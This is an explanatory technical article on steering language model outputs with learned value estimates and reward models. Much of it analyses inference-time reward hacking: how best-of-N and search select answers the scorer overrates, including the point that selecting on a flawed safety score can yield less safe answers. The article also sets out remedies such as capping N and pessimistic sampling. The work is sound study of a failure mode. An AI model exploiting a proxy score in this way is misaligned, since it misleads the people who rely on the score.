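# Safety risks of steering language models with learned value estimates at inference

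## What value estimates are and how they steer generation

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a sampling rule picks one. This repeats until the model produces an end marker. Developers mostly shape the output by training, which changes the model's weights until good answers become likely. Value-guided decoding keeps the weights fixed and changes how tokens are picked. A second learned model estimates how well each unfinished text will turn out, and the sampling rule favours continuations with high estimates.

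The base model is the language model whose probabilities the procedure steers. A prefix is the prompt plus whatever part of the answer has been written so far. The true reward is the quality or safety that people care about. No system can observe it directly, so developers train a reward model, whose score for each finished answer stands in for the true reward. The training data are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a human verdict on which is better, and training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, trained a reward model that agreed with the human verdict on about 75% of held-out pairs.

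The value of a prefix, written V(prefix), is the expected final reward if the base model continues from there. Suppose a mathematics problem gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If the base model would reach the right answer in 36 of every 100 attempts from a half-finished solution, that solution has a value of 0.36. The formal definition in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) implies that the value of a finished answer is its reward, and that the value of an unfinished prefix is the average of the values one token further on, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Ordinary sampling therefore leaves the value unchanged on average, though any single token can raise or lower it.

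Nobody can compute V exactly for realistic text, because V is an average over every possible ending. A critic is a learned model that estimates V.

### Three scores that share a name

Much of the literature speaks of a "process reward model" where one might expect "critic", and the label covers at least three different quantities.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines a process reward as the probability that the latest reasoning step contains no error, and notes that other researchers use the same name for models that behave like value functions. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, the process reward is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. This is a value in the sense above, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

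A step can be correct and still have a low value if it continues a dead-end path. An incorrect step can also have a high value, for example if it contains an arithmetic slip that the base model nearly always catches two lines later. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes correctness and value as possibly orthogonal, and cites a model with separate outputs for correctness and value that did better than a value output alone.

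In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) trained one scorer on 860,000 samples whose labels came from trying to finish the solution, and another on about 264,000 samples in which people had marked the steps. When used to choose among eight candidate answers, the scorer with completion-based labels did slightly better, at 65.9% average accuracy against 64.9%. It did far worse at locating the first wrong step in a solution, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 40.1 against 56.5. The gap in finding errors is much too large to dismiss, but the one-point advantage in choosing answers deserves little weight, since a plain majority vote over the same eight answers reached 66.2%.

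The remaining use of the name is looser and covers what *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls a "heuristic progress metric". One of the paper's examples is ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search). The reward model in ARGS was trained on complete answers, but Khanov and colleagues used it to score fragments. Its training did not make those scores estimates of how an unfinished sentence will end.

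Another approach is to score each step by how much it changes the chance of success, rather than by its correctness or value. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes this because value mixes how good the step is with how good the position was before it.

### How a critic learns

The basic method is older than today's chatbots. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) wanted a model to write text with some attribute, such as formality, that shows only in the finished text. They took finished texts with known labels, cut each one at every position, and gave every prefix the full text's label. A classifier trained on these pairs learns to predict from the opening words whether the full text will be formal. In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet in iambic pentameter, and the system learned to write "pretty" so that "clear" could fall on the tenth syllable. It satisfied the rules in 44%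 of cases, compared with 21% for a conventionally fine-tuned model and 0% for the unsteered model.

Mudgal and colleagues recast the method as regression. The base model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training reduces the squared difference between that score and the critic's output at each prefix of the answer. The score of a single ending is a very noisy estimate of the average over all endings, but the noise cancels over many samples. They prove that, under regularity assumptions, training on these noisy targets converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true values. Their alternative, CD-Q, skips the sampled endings and trains the critic's output to match the average of its own outputs one token later.

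In mathematics, developers often sample several continuations from the same prefix and use them to label it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two standard labels. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and a hard label is 1 if any of them does. If a prefix has a true success rate of 20%, the soft label from eight continuations averages 0.2, but the hard label is 1 about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). A scorer trained on hard labels therefore learns whether the model can still reach the right answer from a prefix, rather than how often it will.

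With all these methods, the estimate depends on which model wrote the continuations. The same prefix can have different values for different models, since a large model may correctly finish nine in ten solutions from a prefix where a small one almost always fails. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor error-finding of their completion-based scorers largely to this dependence, because the completing model can reach a right answer from a wrong step or a wrong answer from a right step. The definition also assumes that the base model continues without steering. Once a critic intervenes at every step, the continuation no longer comes from the distribution that the estimate describes.

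### From a score to a choice

The simplest method is best-of-N. The base model writes N complete answers independently, a reward model scores each one once, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. A critic can also do the scoring, since a finished answer's value is the same as its reward. Because scoring happens only after the answers are complete, an answer with a weak opening and a strong finish can still be selected, but the procedure cannot devote extra computation to a promising start.

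Token reweighting sits at the other extreme and intervenes at every token. Mudgal and colleagues derive it from a trade-off between two goals: raise the expected value of the next prefix, and stay close to the base model. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is the average, over text drawn from the steered model, of the logarithm of how much more probable that text has become than it was under the base model. The unit is the nat, and identical distributions have a divergence of zero. (For best-of-N, a bound on the divergence depends on N alone.) The rule that strikes the best balance is

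new probability of a token ∝ base probability × exp(λ × V(prefix + token)),

where the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results to sum to one. The setting λ controls the strength of the steering. At λ = 0 the base model's probabilities stand, and as λ grows the values crowd out everything else.

Suppose someone asks what to do about a nosebleed, and the model has written "Lean" so far. The numbers in the table are invented, and for simplicity it includes only three possible next tokens.

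| Next token | Base probability | Value after it | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| back | 0.600 | 0.2 | 0.497 | 0.114 |
| over | 0.300 | 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.256 |
| forward | 0.100 | 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.630 |

At λ = 5, the weight for "forward" is 0.1 × exp(4.5) ≈ 9.00. The weights for "back" and "over" are 1.63 and 3.65, and dividing 9.00 by the total of 14.29 gives "forward" a probability of 0.630. The average value under the base probabilities is 0.36, which is also the value of the prefix "Lean". The average rises to 0.42 at λ = 1 and 0.72 at λ = 5, while the KL divergence for this one choice rises from 0.03 to 0.93 nats. Because λ only multiplies the value in the exponent, reversing its sign steers generation toward low-value text with the same critic.

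In FUDGE, a closely related method, Yang and Klein multiply each base probability by the predicted chance that the finished text will have the desired attribute. This follows Bayes' rule, and it matches the formula above if the score is the logarithm of that chance and λ is 1. But with a general reward, the formula falls short of the ideal for whole answers. Rohatgi and colleagues use a version in which the exact weight for a prefix is the average of exp(λ × reward) over its endings, rather than the exponential of the average reward. If a prefix has a 10% chance of earning a reward of 1 and otherwise earns 0, the exact weight at λ = 5 is about 15.7, while the exponential of the average reward is about 1.65. Reweighting by exp(λ × V) therefore gives prefixes with a small chance of a high reward much less weight than the whole-answer ideal would. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their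 token-by-token objective is the more restrictive one.

How often the critic runs depends on its design. One design needs one call per token. FUDGE scores only the base model's 200 most likely candidates, and ARGS runs the reward model separately on each of k candidates, with k = 10 in the main experiments. No variant revises a token after choosing it, so if a token leads to bad text, later steps can only choose the best continuation still available.

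ARGS showed that even a heuristic score can change a model's output. Using greedy selection (always taking the top-scoring token), Khanov and colleagues raised the average reward by 19.56% over unguided decoding, and GPT-4 rated the steered answers as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. The GPT-4 comparison is more informative than the reward figure, which comes from the same reward model that did the steering. When they increased the weight on the score beyond a certain point, the average reward began to fall. Researchers still use ARGS and best-of-N as baselines, for instance in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

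Block-wise search lies between token reweighting and best-of-N. The base model writes K candidate blocks of M tokens each, and the critic scores each block once, at its end. The best block is added to the prefix, and the other K − 1 are permanently discarded. Mudgal and colleagues found that the method could match the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. It also lets a user start reading after M tokens instead of waiting for N full answers.

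Beam search keeps several prefixes at once. With a budget of four and two branches per prefix, the system holds two partial answers, writes two continuations of each, scores all four with the critic, and keeps the two highest-scoring ones. For a budget of N, the critic runs N times per round. If both kept continuations come from the same prefix, the other prefix is lost and the search cannot return to it. Keeping more than one prefix reduces the effect of a bad judgement in any one round, as long as a decent alternative is among those kept.

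Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through the Go programs of the AlphaGo series, does allow second thoughts. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied it to text with a critic that already existed. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, trains a value model alongside the language model, and most developers discard it afterwards. Before committing to a token, their PPO-MCTS procedure runs a number of simulations, each in four stages:

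1. Select. Starting from the current prefix, the procedure walks down the tree of continuations it has explored so far. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest sum of estimated value and an exploration bonus. The bonus is larger for tokens that the language model finds likely and smaller for branches with many visits.
2. Expand. On reaching an unexplored prefix, it adds that prefix's most likely next tokens to the tree.
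3. Evaluate. The critic scores the new prefix, in one call per simulation. If the text has already ended, the final reward takes the critic's place.
4. Back up. The procedure updates the averages and visit counts of every prefix on the path back to the start.

After the last simulation it picks the next token according to how many visits each candidate received. A branch that looked poor at first can win later, because its bonus grows as its rivals collect visits. That freedom ends when the procedure commits to a token and moves on. (Rohatgi and colleagues go further with an algorithm that can erase tokens it has already written.)

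The method requires many critic calls for every token of output. In Liu and colleagues' tests of steering a text's sentiment, it raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive sentiment and 26 for negative, compared with sampling from the same PPO-trained model. Best-of-N with 50 candidates and the same critic achieved little or nothing on that task. In a test with helpful and harmless chatbots, the method raised the win rate in human evaluation by 5 points.

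### A critic that helps: value-guided search

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented success on long reasoning. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and their reasoning does not divide neatly into steps, so labels for individual steps are expensive and somewhat arbitrary. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a critic without using steps. For each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, they collected 14 attempts from four DeepSeek models of different sizes, cut every attempt at four random points, and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finish from each point. An automatic checker labelled each ending as correct, incorrect or too long. Filtering left 2.5 million labelled traces, which they used to train the critic, also with 1.5 billion parameters, as a three-way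 classifier. Its estimate of V is the probability it assigns to "correct".

At inference they ran beam search over blocks of 4,096 tokens, with two branches per prefix and, for larger budgets, several independent searches in parallel. They chose the final answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by the critic's scores. Because the critic runs only at the end of each block, it adds well under 1% to the compute used for generation.

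The test set was four American high-school competitions with 30 problems each. With a budget of 256 generations (64 according to the paper's abstract), the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 45.7% under guided search and 39.7% under a plain majority vote. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 41.0% at medium effort with one attempt per problem. Weighting the votes by the critic's scores without any search yielded 43.2%, so more than half of the gain came from judging finished answers and the rest from steering unfinished ones. Accuracy dropped when Wang and colleagues chose the blocks at random and kept everything else the same, which shows that the steering contributes. The guided answers were also about 12% shorter on average.

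Search did not bring the same improvement when the system returned the single highest-scoring answer instead of taking a weighted vote at the end. The benefit also shrank as the steered model differed more from the one that had written the training continuations. For a DeepSeek model of 7 billion parameters, guided search beat the majority vote by 56.4% to 50.5%. At 14 billion parameters the margin was 61.0% to 59.6%, a difference of fewer than two answers on 120 problems. On one of the four competitions, the 2025 AIME, the guided 14-billion model did worse than the vote, with 59.6% against 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning may be starting to fall outside what their critic had learned from. They recommend training new critics for stronger models, which takes fairly few resources with their method.

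### Where laboratories use learned values

Formal mathematics is the clearest case. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a theorem prover from the company Harmonic in which one large model both proposes the next fragment of a proof in the language Lean and estimates the value of the resulting position. A variant of Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. The model learned to estimate value from positions that the search had proved and nearby positions that it had disproved or failed to prove after considerable effort. Aristotle solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024), whose method was published in *Nature* in November 2025, also combines tree search with a learned value output. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems of the 2024 Olympiad. In both systems Lean checks the completed proof, so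 an error in the value estimate wastes search time but cannot make a false proof pass.

OpenAI has applied a learned score to finished programs, which is closer to best-of-N than to steering. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), its o1-ioi system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, grouped them by behaviour, and ranked the groups partly by a learned scoring function and partly by tests.

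*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company's report on its reasoning model, lists process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. Text generation has an exponentially larger search space than chess, and the developers found a fine-grained critic inherently hard to train, which undermined their plan to improve the model and critic together over repeated rounds. They acknowledge that tree search with an already trained critic can improve results at inference. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reaches the compatible conclusion that tree search helps most when something reliable, such as a numeric checker or unit tests, can verify the final result.

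## How picking the highest score favours overrated answers

Best-of-N selects only once, which makes it the easiest place to see what selection does with a scorer's mistakes. Write the score of each answer as

score = true quality + error.

If a scorer's errors average zero over all answers and are independent of one another, the top-scoring answer will still usually have a positive error. With the other candidates' scores held fixed, a candidate wins only if its own error is large enough to lift it above the best of them, so its average error when it wins is higher than its average error over all cases, which is zero. This is true of every candidate, so the winner's error is positive on average.

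If ten answers are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the top score exceeds the chosen answer's true quality by 1.54σ on average. The excess grows to 2.51σ with 100 answers and 3.24σ with 1,000, although the chosen answer is no better.

Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated the item's value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) equates it with the "optimizer's curse" that Smith and Winkler described in 2006, and splits the winner's lead into a real part and an illusory part. When quality and error both follow normal distributions, the real fraction equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in quality. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, that share is one half. The best of 100 answers then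 scores 3.55 above the average answer, of which about 1.77 is quality and 1.77 is error. The overestimate is largest when the candidates are equally good. According to *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), differences in quality can only reduce it, since a clearly better candidate needs less luck to win.

Accepting any answer that scores above a threshold also favours overrated answers, even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a proposed change is harmful, with a true effect of −1, and we measure that effect with a normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we accept the change whenever its measured effect is positive, we will accept it about 16% of the time, and the error in those cases will average 1.53.

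### A proposed limit on the number of candidates

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, turned this bias into a rule for how widely to search. In their model, one candidate is correct and the other N − 1 are wrong and equally bad. The correct one is better by a gap Δ, and all the errors are normal with standard deviation σ. The correct candidate gets a single draw of luck, so its expected score equals its quality. The best of the wrong candidates has the luckiest of N − 1 draws, and its expected score exceeds its quality by roughly

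σ √(2 log(N − 1)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Once this bonus is larger than Δ, the best wrong candidate outscores the correct one on average. Solving for N gives the proposed maximum number of useful candidates:

1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

With Δ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the limit is 1 + 7.39, or about 8 candidates. Halving the error σ to 0.25 raises the limit to almost 3,000, while doubling it to 1 lowers the limit to fewer than three. If the formula is right, improving the scorer helps far more than widening the search. In the beam search that Dalal and colleagues used, a search of width k generates k continuations from each of k prefixes, or k² candidates per round, so a limit of 8 allows a width of at most 2.

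They tested widths 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote the reasoning steps. The two scorers were Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the base model itself finds the text. Low perplexity counted as a high score. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without selection (width 1) and at width 4.

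| Base model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Scoring with the process reward model produced gains of 3.4 to 8.9 points. Scoring with perplexity made no difference for Qwen and produced losses of 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two models. Those losses are uncertain, because the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 and 2.7 points. Still, the same models with the same search did consistently better with the process reward model than with perplexity, which is hard to explain unless the scorer's quality matters.

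The formula remains untested. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred a maximum width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model from the same accuracy curves that the formula was meant to predict, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute the maximum exactly from data. Accuracy under the process reward model had not started to fall by width 4, and wider searches were impractical because one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single GPU. The experiment also repeated the selection for up to 24 steps, whereas the formula describes a single step.

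Dalal and colleagues' closer look at individual selections is a useful diagnostic. For Mistral on high-school biology, perplexity-guided search at width 4 scored 59.7%, against 63.0% without selection. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1, and in one of these a wrong path scored 0.009 higher than the correct one. They also report 25 questions that the single sample got right and the wider search got wrong, where the wrong path had the higher score. This is weak evidence, because the search favours high-scoring paths whether or not they are correct. They advise looking at the margins in a small trial run and checking whether width 2 beats width 1 on problems with known answers.

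### When more candidates make the answer worse

In the worked example, picking the highest score still beats picking at random well beyond the limit of 8 candidates. With 8 candidates, the correct one has the highest score about 71% of the time, while a random pick finds it 12.5% of the time. With 100 candidates, the figures are 32% and 1%. Accuracy falls as N grows because every added candidate is wrong in this model, which makes a random pick worse too. The square-root formula also overstates the bonus in small pools. With exact values, the average score of the best wrong candidate does not overtake the correct one until there are more than 25 wrong candidates. Dalal and colleagues present the single correct candidate as a worst case, and their limit as a lower bound on the safe width.

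In real sampling, a base model that is right 20% of the time gives about 20 correct answers in 100 samples, and the 101st is as likely to be correct as the first. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected true quality of the highest-scoring answer never falls as the number of samples N grows, provided that the samples are independent draws from the same model and the scoring errors are normal with the same spread for good and bad answers. Under these assumptions, average quality rises with the score, at a rate equal to the variance in quality among answers with that score divided by the error variance σ². That rate cannot be negative, and an extra sample never lowers the winning score. The winning score overestimates quality by more as N grows, but this winner's curse does not by itself make the chosen answers worse.

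What would? Gui and colleagues answer with a curve. Sort all the answers that the base model might write by score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at percentile u. The expected quality under best-of-N is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du.

As the number of candidates N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) shifts towards the highest-scoring answers. At N = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of answers by score. Adding candidates can lower the expected quality only if Q decreases somewhere, and at large N the expected quality depends almost entirely on Q at the highest scores.

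Suppose a scorer ranks answers perfectly, except that the 5% it scores highest are worthless. An answer's quality equals its score percentile (0.60 at the 60th) up to the 95th, and is 0 above that. A random answer then has an expected quality of 0.45. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers raises this to 0.62, the most this method can achieve. With 14 or more answers, it does worse than picking at random, and with 50 the expected quality is 0.07. Because the scorer is right about 95% of what the model writes, testing it on ordinary samples would give little reason to worry.

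Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out when such a decline is inevitable. The outcome depends on how quality changes with the score at the bottom and top of the ranking. If quality rises with the score at the bottom but falls with it at the top, expected quality improves and then declines as the number of candidates, N, grows. If quality falls with the score at both ends, any selection by score does harm. If it rises at both ends, adding candidates keeps helping. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, expected quality declines before it improves.

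Their theorem also goes too far in stating that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded measure of quality. If the example is changed so that the top 0.1% of answers are perfect, expected quality peaks at N = 4, falls to 0.09 near N = 77, and rises back to 0.63 by N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove instead that the curve for N has no more turns than Q has. This correction does not affect the prediction of eventual decline, which depends only on the top of the ranking.

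Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, is to stop at the peak. It needs a calibration sample of answers with both a score and a measurement of true quality. The algorithm converts the scores to percentiles and finds the N at which further candidates stop helping, by solving

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

In the example with the worthless top 5%, the solution is 3.9, which rounds to 4. The same idea can tune soft best-of-N, which picks among N candidates at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). It can also tune the paper's own variant, Best-of-Poisson, which generates one plus a Poisson-distributed number of candidates and returns the best. With only one setting to adjust, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the distribution that achieves the same average score with the least KL divergence from the base model.

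The first test of hedging used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with true quality altered so that it fell as the score rose in the top few percent. When this reversal covered the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N from about 50 candidates onwards. The second test used small reward models trained on preferences generated by a larger one, which served as the measure of true quality. In some runs, a quarter of the preference labels were corrupted. When true quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, hedging recovered the peak. When the small model disagreed with the large one from the start, the best setting was not to select by score at all.

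A drawback of hedging is that it needs calibration data, a sample of answers like those the system will produce, labelled with their true quality or with scores from a trusted but more expensive judge. The resulting N is also an average over prompts, so it can be too high for some and too low for others.

### Light and heavy error tails

Whether Q bends down at the top depends on whether very high scores belong mostly to good answers or to badly overrated ones. That balance depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of its extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

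The table shows, for four invented scorers, how many times more likely an answer of quality 1 is to receive a given score than an answer of quality 0. In the first three columns, the scorer's errors are independent of quality and have a scale of 1. In the last column, they are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the better answer and 2 for the worse one.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | Normal, but larger on the worse answer |
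|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 13,360 | 2.7 | 1.5 | less than 0.00000000001 |

A score of 10 could come from an answer worth 1 with an error of 9, or from an answer worth 0 with an error of 10. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that the score is strong evidence for the better answer. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tail is exactly exponential, every high score provides the same modest evidence. If errors are heavy-tailed, errors of 9 and 10 are almost equally common, and the evidence shrinks towards zero as scores rise.

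Gui and colleagues prove the matching results for best-of-N when quality is bounded. As N grows, expected quality approaches the best possible with normal errors and rises to a plateau with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to that of an unselected answer, so if selection helps at any N, some finite N is best. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, normal errors never caused a decline, while Student's t errors caused one in every setting with 6 degrees of freedom or fewer. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality must also fall eventually, but it had not started to by N = 512.

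*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reached a similar conclusion earlier. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, but two of its theorems cover keeping only the answers that score above a threshold t. Both assume that errors in the score are independent of quality. If the errors have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the kept answers approaches the average for all answers as t grows. If the errors are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept answers grows without bound.

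Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality can therefore make selection useless, but in the limit the chosen answer is no worse than a random one. Selection does worse than that only if the errors depend on quality, as in the last column of the table. Gui and colleagues show that when errors are normally distributed and their spread varies with quality, the winner's quality approaches whichever level the scorer judges least precisely. If the scorer is least precise on bad answers, best-of-N ends up worse than no selection. One simulated scorer that failed in this way still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time. A scorer whose mistakes systematically favour bad answers has the same effect even if the spread of its errors is constant. Selecting on a safety score could therefore produce less safe answers than choosing at random if the score's errors are larger on unsafe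 answers.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate the dependence with a scorer that makes normal errors on middling answers (quality between −1 and 1) and none on the rest. At very high scores, almost all the answers are overrated middling ones, because excellent ones are too rare. They give the limiting quality as 0, the overall average, but it should be 1, since normal errors still favour the top of the middling range. Quality still stalls, as they argue, even though the scorer is right on average at every level of quality.

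It is harder to establish the shape of the error tails in real reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that scores looked roughly normally distributed on the most realistic text they tried. Results for the larger model, Starling, were ambiguous on random tokens. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but other researchers had already measured overoptimization in reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for this is that errors and quality are not independent.

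Gui and colleagues' data on real reward models fit that explanation. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 candidates per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, incorrect answers were over-represented in the top eighth of the ranking, and all six involved writing code. With a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the correctness of the selected answers on the code task had fallen by 16.5 percentage points by N = 32, and the decline began with the second candidate. Correctness also fell by 7.6 points with a 340-billion-parameter model, so greater size did not prevent the problem. The other 59 combinations did not show this defect, but results from 32 candidates can't establish what happens at 1,000.

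Predicting where a lower N would help requires labelled answers. When Gui and colleagues used only the spread of the top scores, their predictions were worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.355 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Checking whether the top-ranked answers were correct gave an AUC of 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy gave 0.972. This is a reason to be careful with Best-of-Tails, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2026, because it uses the shape of the score distribution to decide how strongly to favour the top-scoring answers. Gui and colleagues lacked the data for a direct comparison with it. They propose capping N on the flagged tasks at a value chosen using half of the labelled data. On the other half, the cap recovered 9.2 points of correctness in the six bad combinations, about as much as applying a soft selection rule everywhere.

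### Rare errors and coverage

Best-of-N can return only answers that the base model can write. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that its chance of finding a rare overrated answer therefore depends on how often the base model produces one and how many samples are drawn. For example, a reward model might score everything correctly except one kind of worthless answer, which it scores above all others. If the base model writes this kind once in 1,000 answers, best-of-N returns it 0.1% of the time with one sample, 1% with 10, and 63% with 1,000. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats at N = 1,000.

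Rarity can also protect against overrated answers. Kwa and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for token strings that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary text, but the chance that their base model would write it was about e to the power of −1,340, so no feasible number of samples would produce it.

Useful answers can be rare as well, which is why N cannot simply stay small. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the conflict through coverage, meaning how often the base model already writes the answers one hopes to get. Their coefficient C is the average, over the answers of an ideal policy, of how many times more probable the ideal policy makes them than the base model does. If good answers make up 1 in 50 of the base model's output and the ideal policy writes only those,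 in the same proportions, then C is 50. Let R be the largest possible reward, and let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's ordinary answers. Up to constant factors, the expected reward of best-of-N falls short of the ideal by no more than

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √N · ε.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because best-of-N can multiply the probability of any answer by up to N, including the answers with the largest errors. The best compromise is an N proportional to (1/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). The best possible algorithm has a shortfall proportional to ε. Making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate would improve the guarantee for best-of-N only 100-fold.

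Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the damage grows in proportion to √N · ε, up to logarithmic factors. These are worst cases and do not show that every reward model behaves this way. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal if the ideal policy makes no answer much more probable than the base model does.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, stops N from controlling two things at once. The method aims for the distribution

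new probability = base probability × max(0, (score − c) / β),

with the cutoff c set so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the best distribution under a penalty on chi-squared divergence. That measure squares the ratio between new and old probabilities, so it grows fast when any answer becomes many times more likely. Suppose four equally common answers score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. At β = 0.25 the cutoff is 0.3, the two lower answers drop out, and the others receive probabilities of 30% and 70%. A larger β spreads the choice more evenly.

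To sample from the distribution, the algorithm draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate c. It then goes through candidates one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. A larger N brings the output closer to the intended distribution without favouring the highest-scoring answers more strongly. No answer can become more than about R/β times as probable as before, however large N is. With the right β, the method reaches the best possible guarantee, and increasing N never weakens that guarantee.

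In their experiments, Huang and colleagues let each method draw up to 8,192 answers per question. The base model Phi-3-Mini answered questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With OASST, a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to no selection, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest of the four reward models, best-of-N gained 13.1% and pessimism 12.4%. On harder competition problems, with that same reward model, pessimism gained 26.7% and best-of-N 21.7%. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, and the comparison favours pessimism because they picked the best β for it but kept N fixed for best-of-N. They suggest that the gains are small because answers to these tasks are scored only as right or wrong, a case where their theory already predicts good results for best-of-N.

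The method needs somewhat more samples than a well-tuned best-of-N, on the order of 1/ε instead of (1/ε)^(2/3). The ideal β depends on C and ε, which nobody knows in practice, so users have to tune it. A poor choice of β lowers quality somewhat but, unlike a poor choice of N, does not risk a collapse as the budget grows.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A penalty on probability ratios applies to every answer that selection makes more likely, even if the reward model scores it correctly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and penalise individual answers instead. They assume that a reward model is reliable on typical answers and errs on unusual ones, which are more likely to enter the pool as N grows.

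To measure how unusual an answer is, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations, using ordinary answers that the base model wrote. The prediction error is low on text like the training answers and higher on unfamiliar text. The rule is to return the candidate with the highest value of

score − w × prediction error,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same kind of error with the opposite sign, as a reward for curiosity.

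Yu and colleagues tested the rule with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, using up to N = 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then also applied it to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied reasoning benchmark (BBH-Hard). Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
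|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

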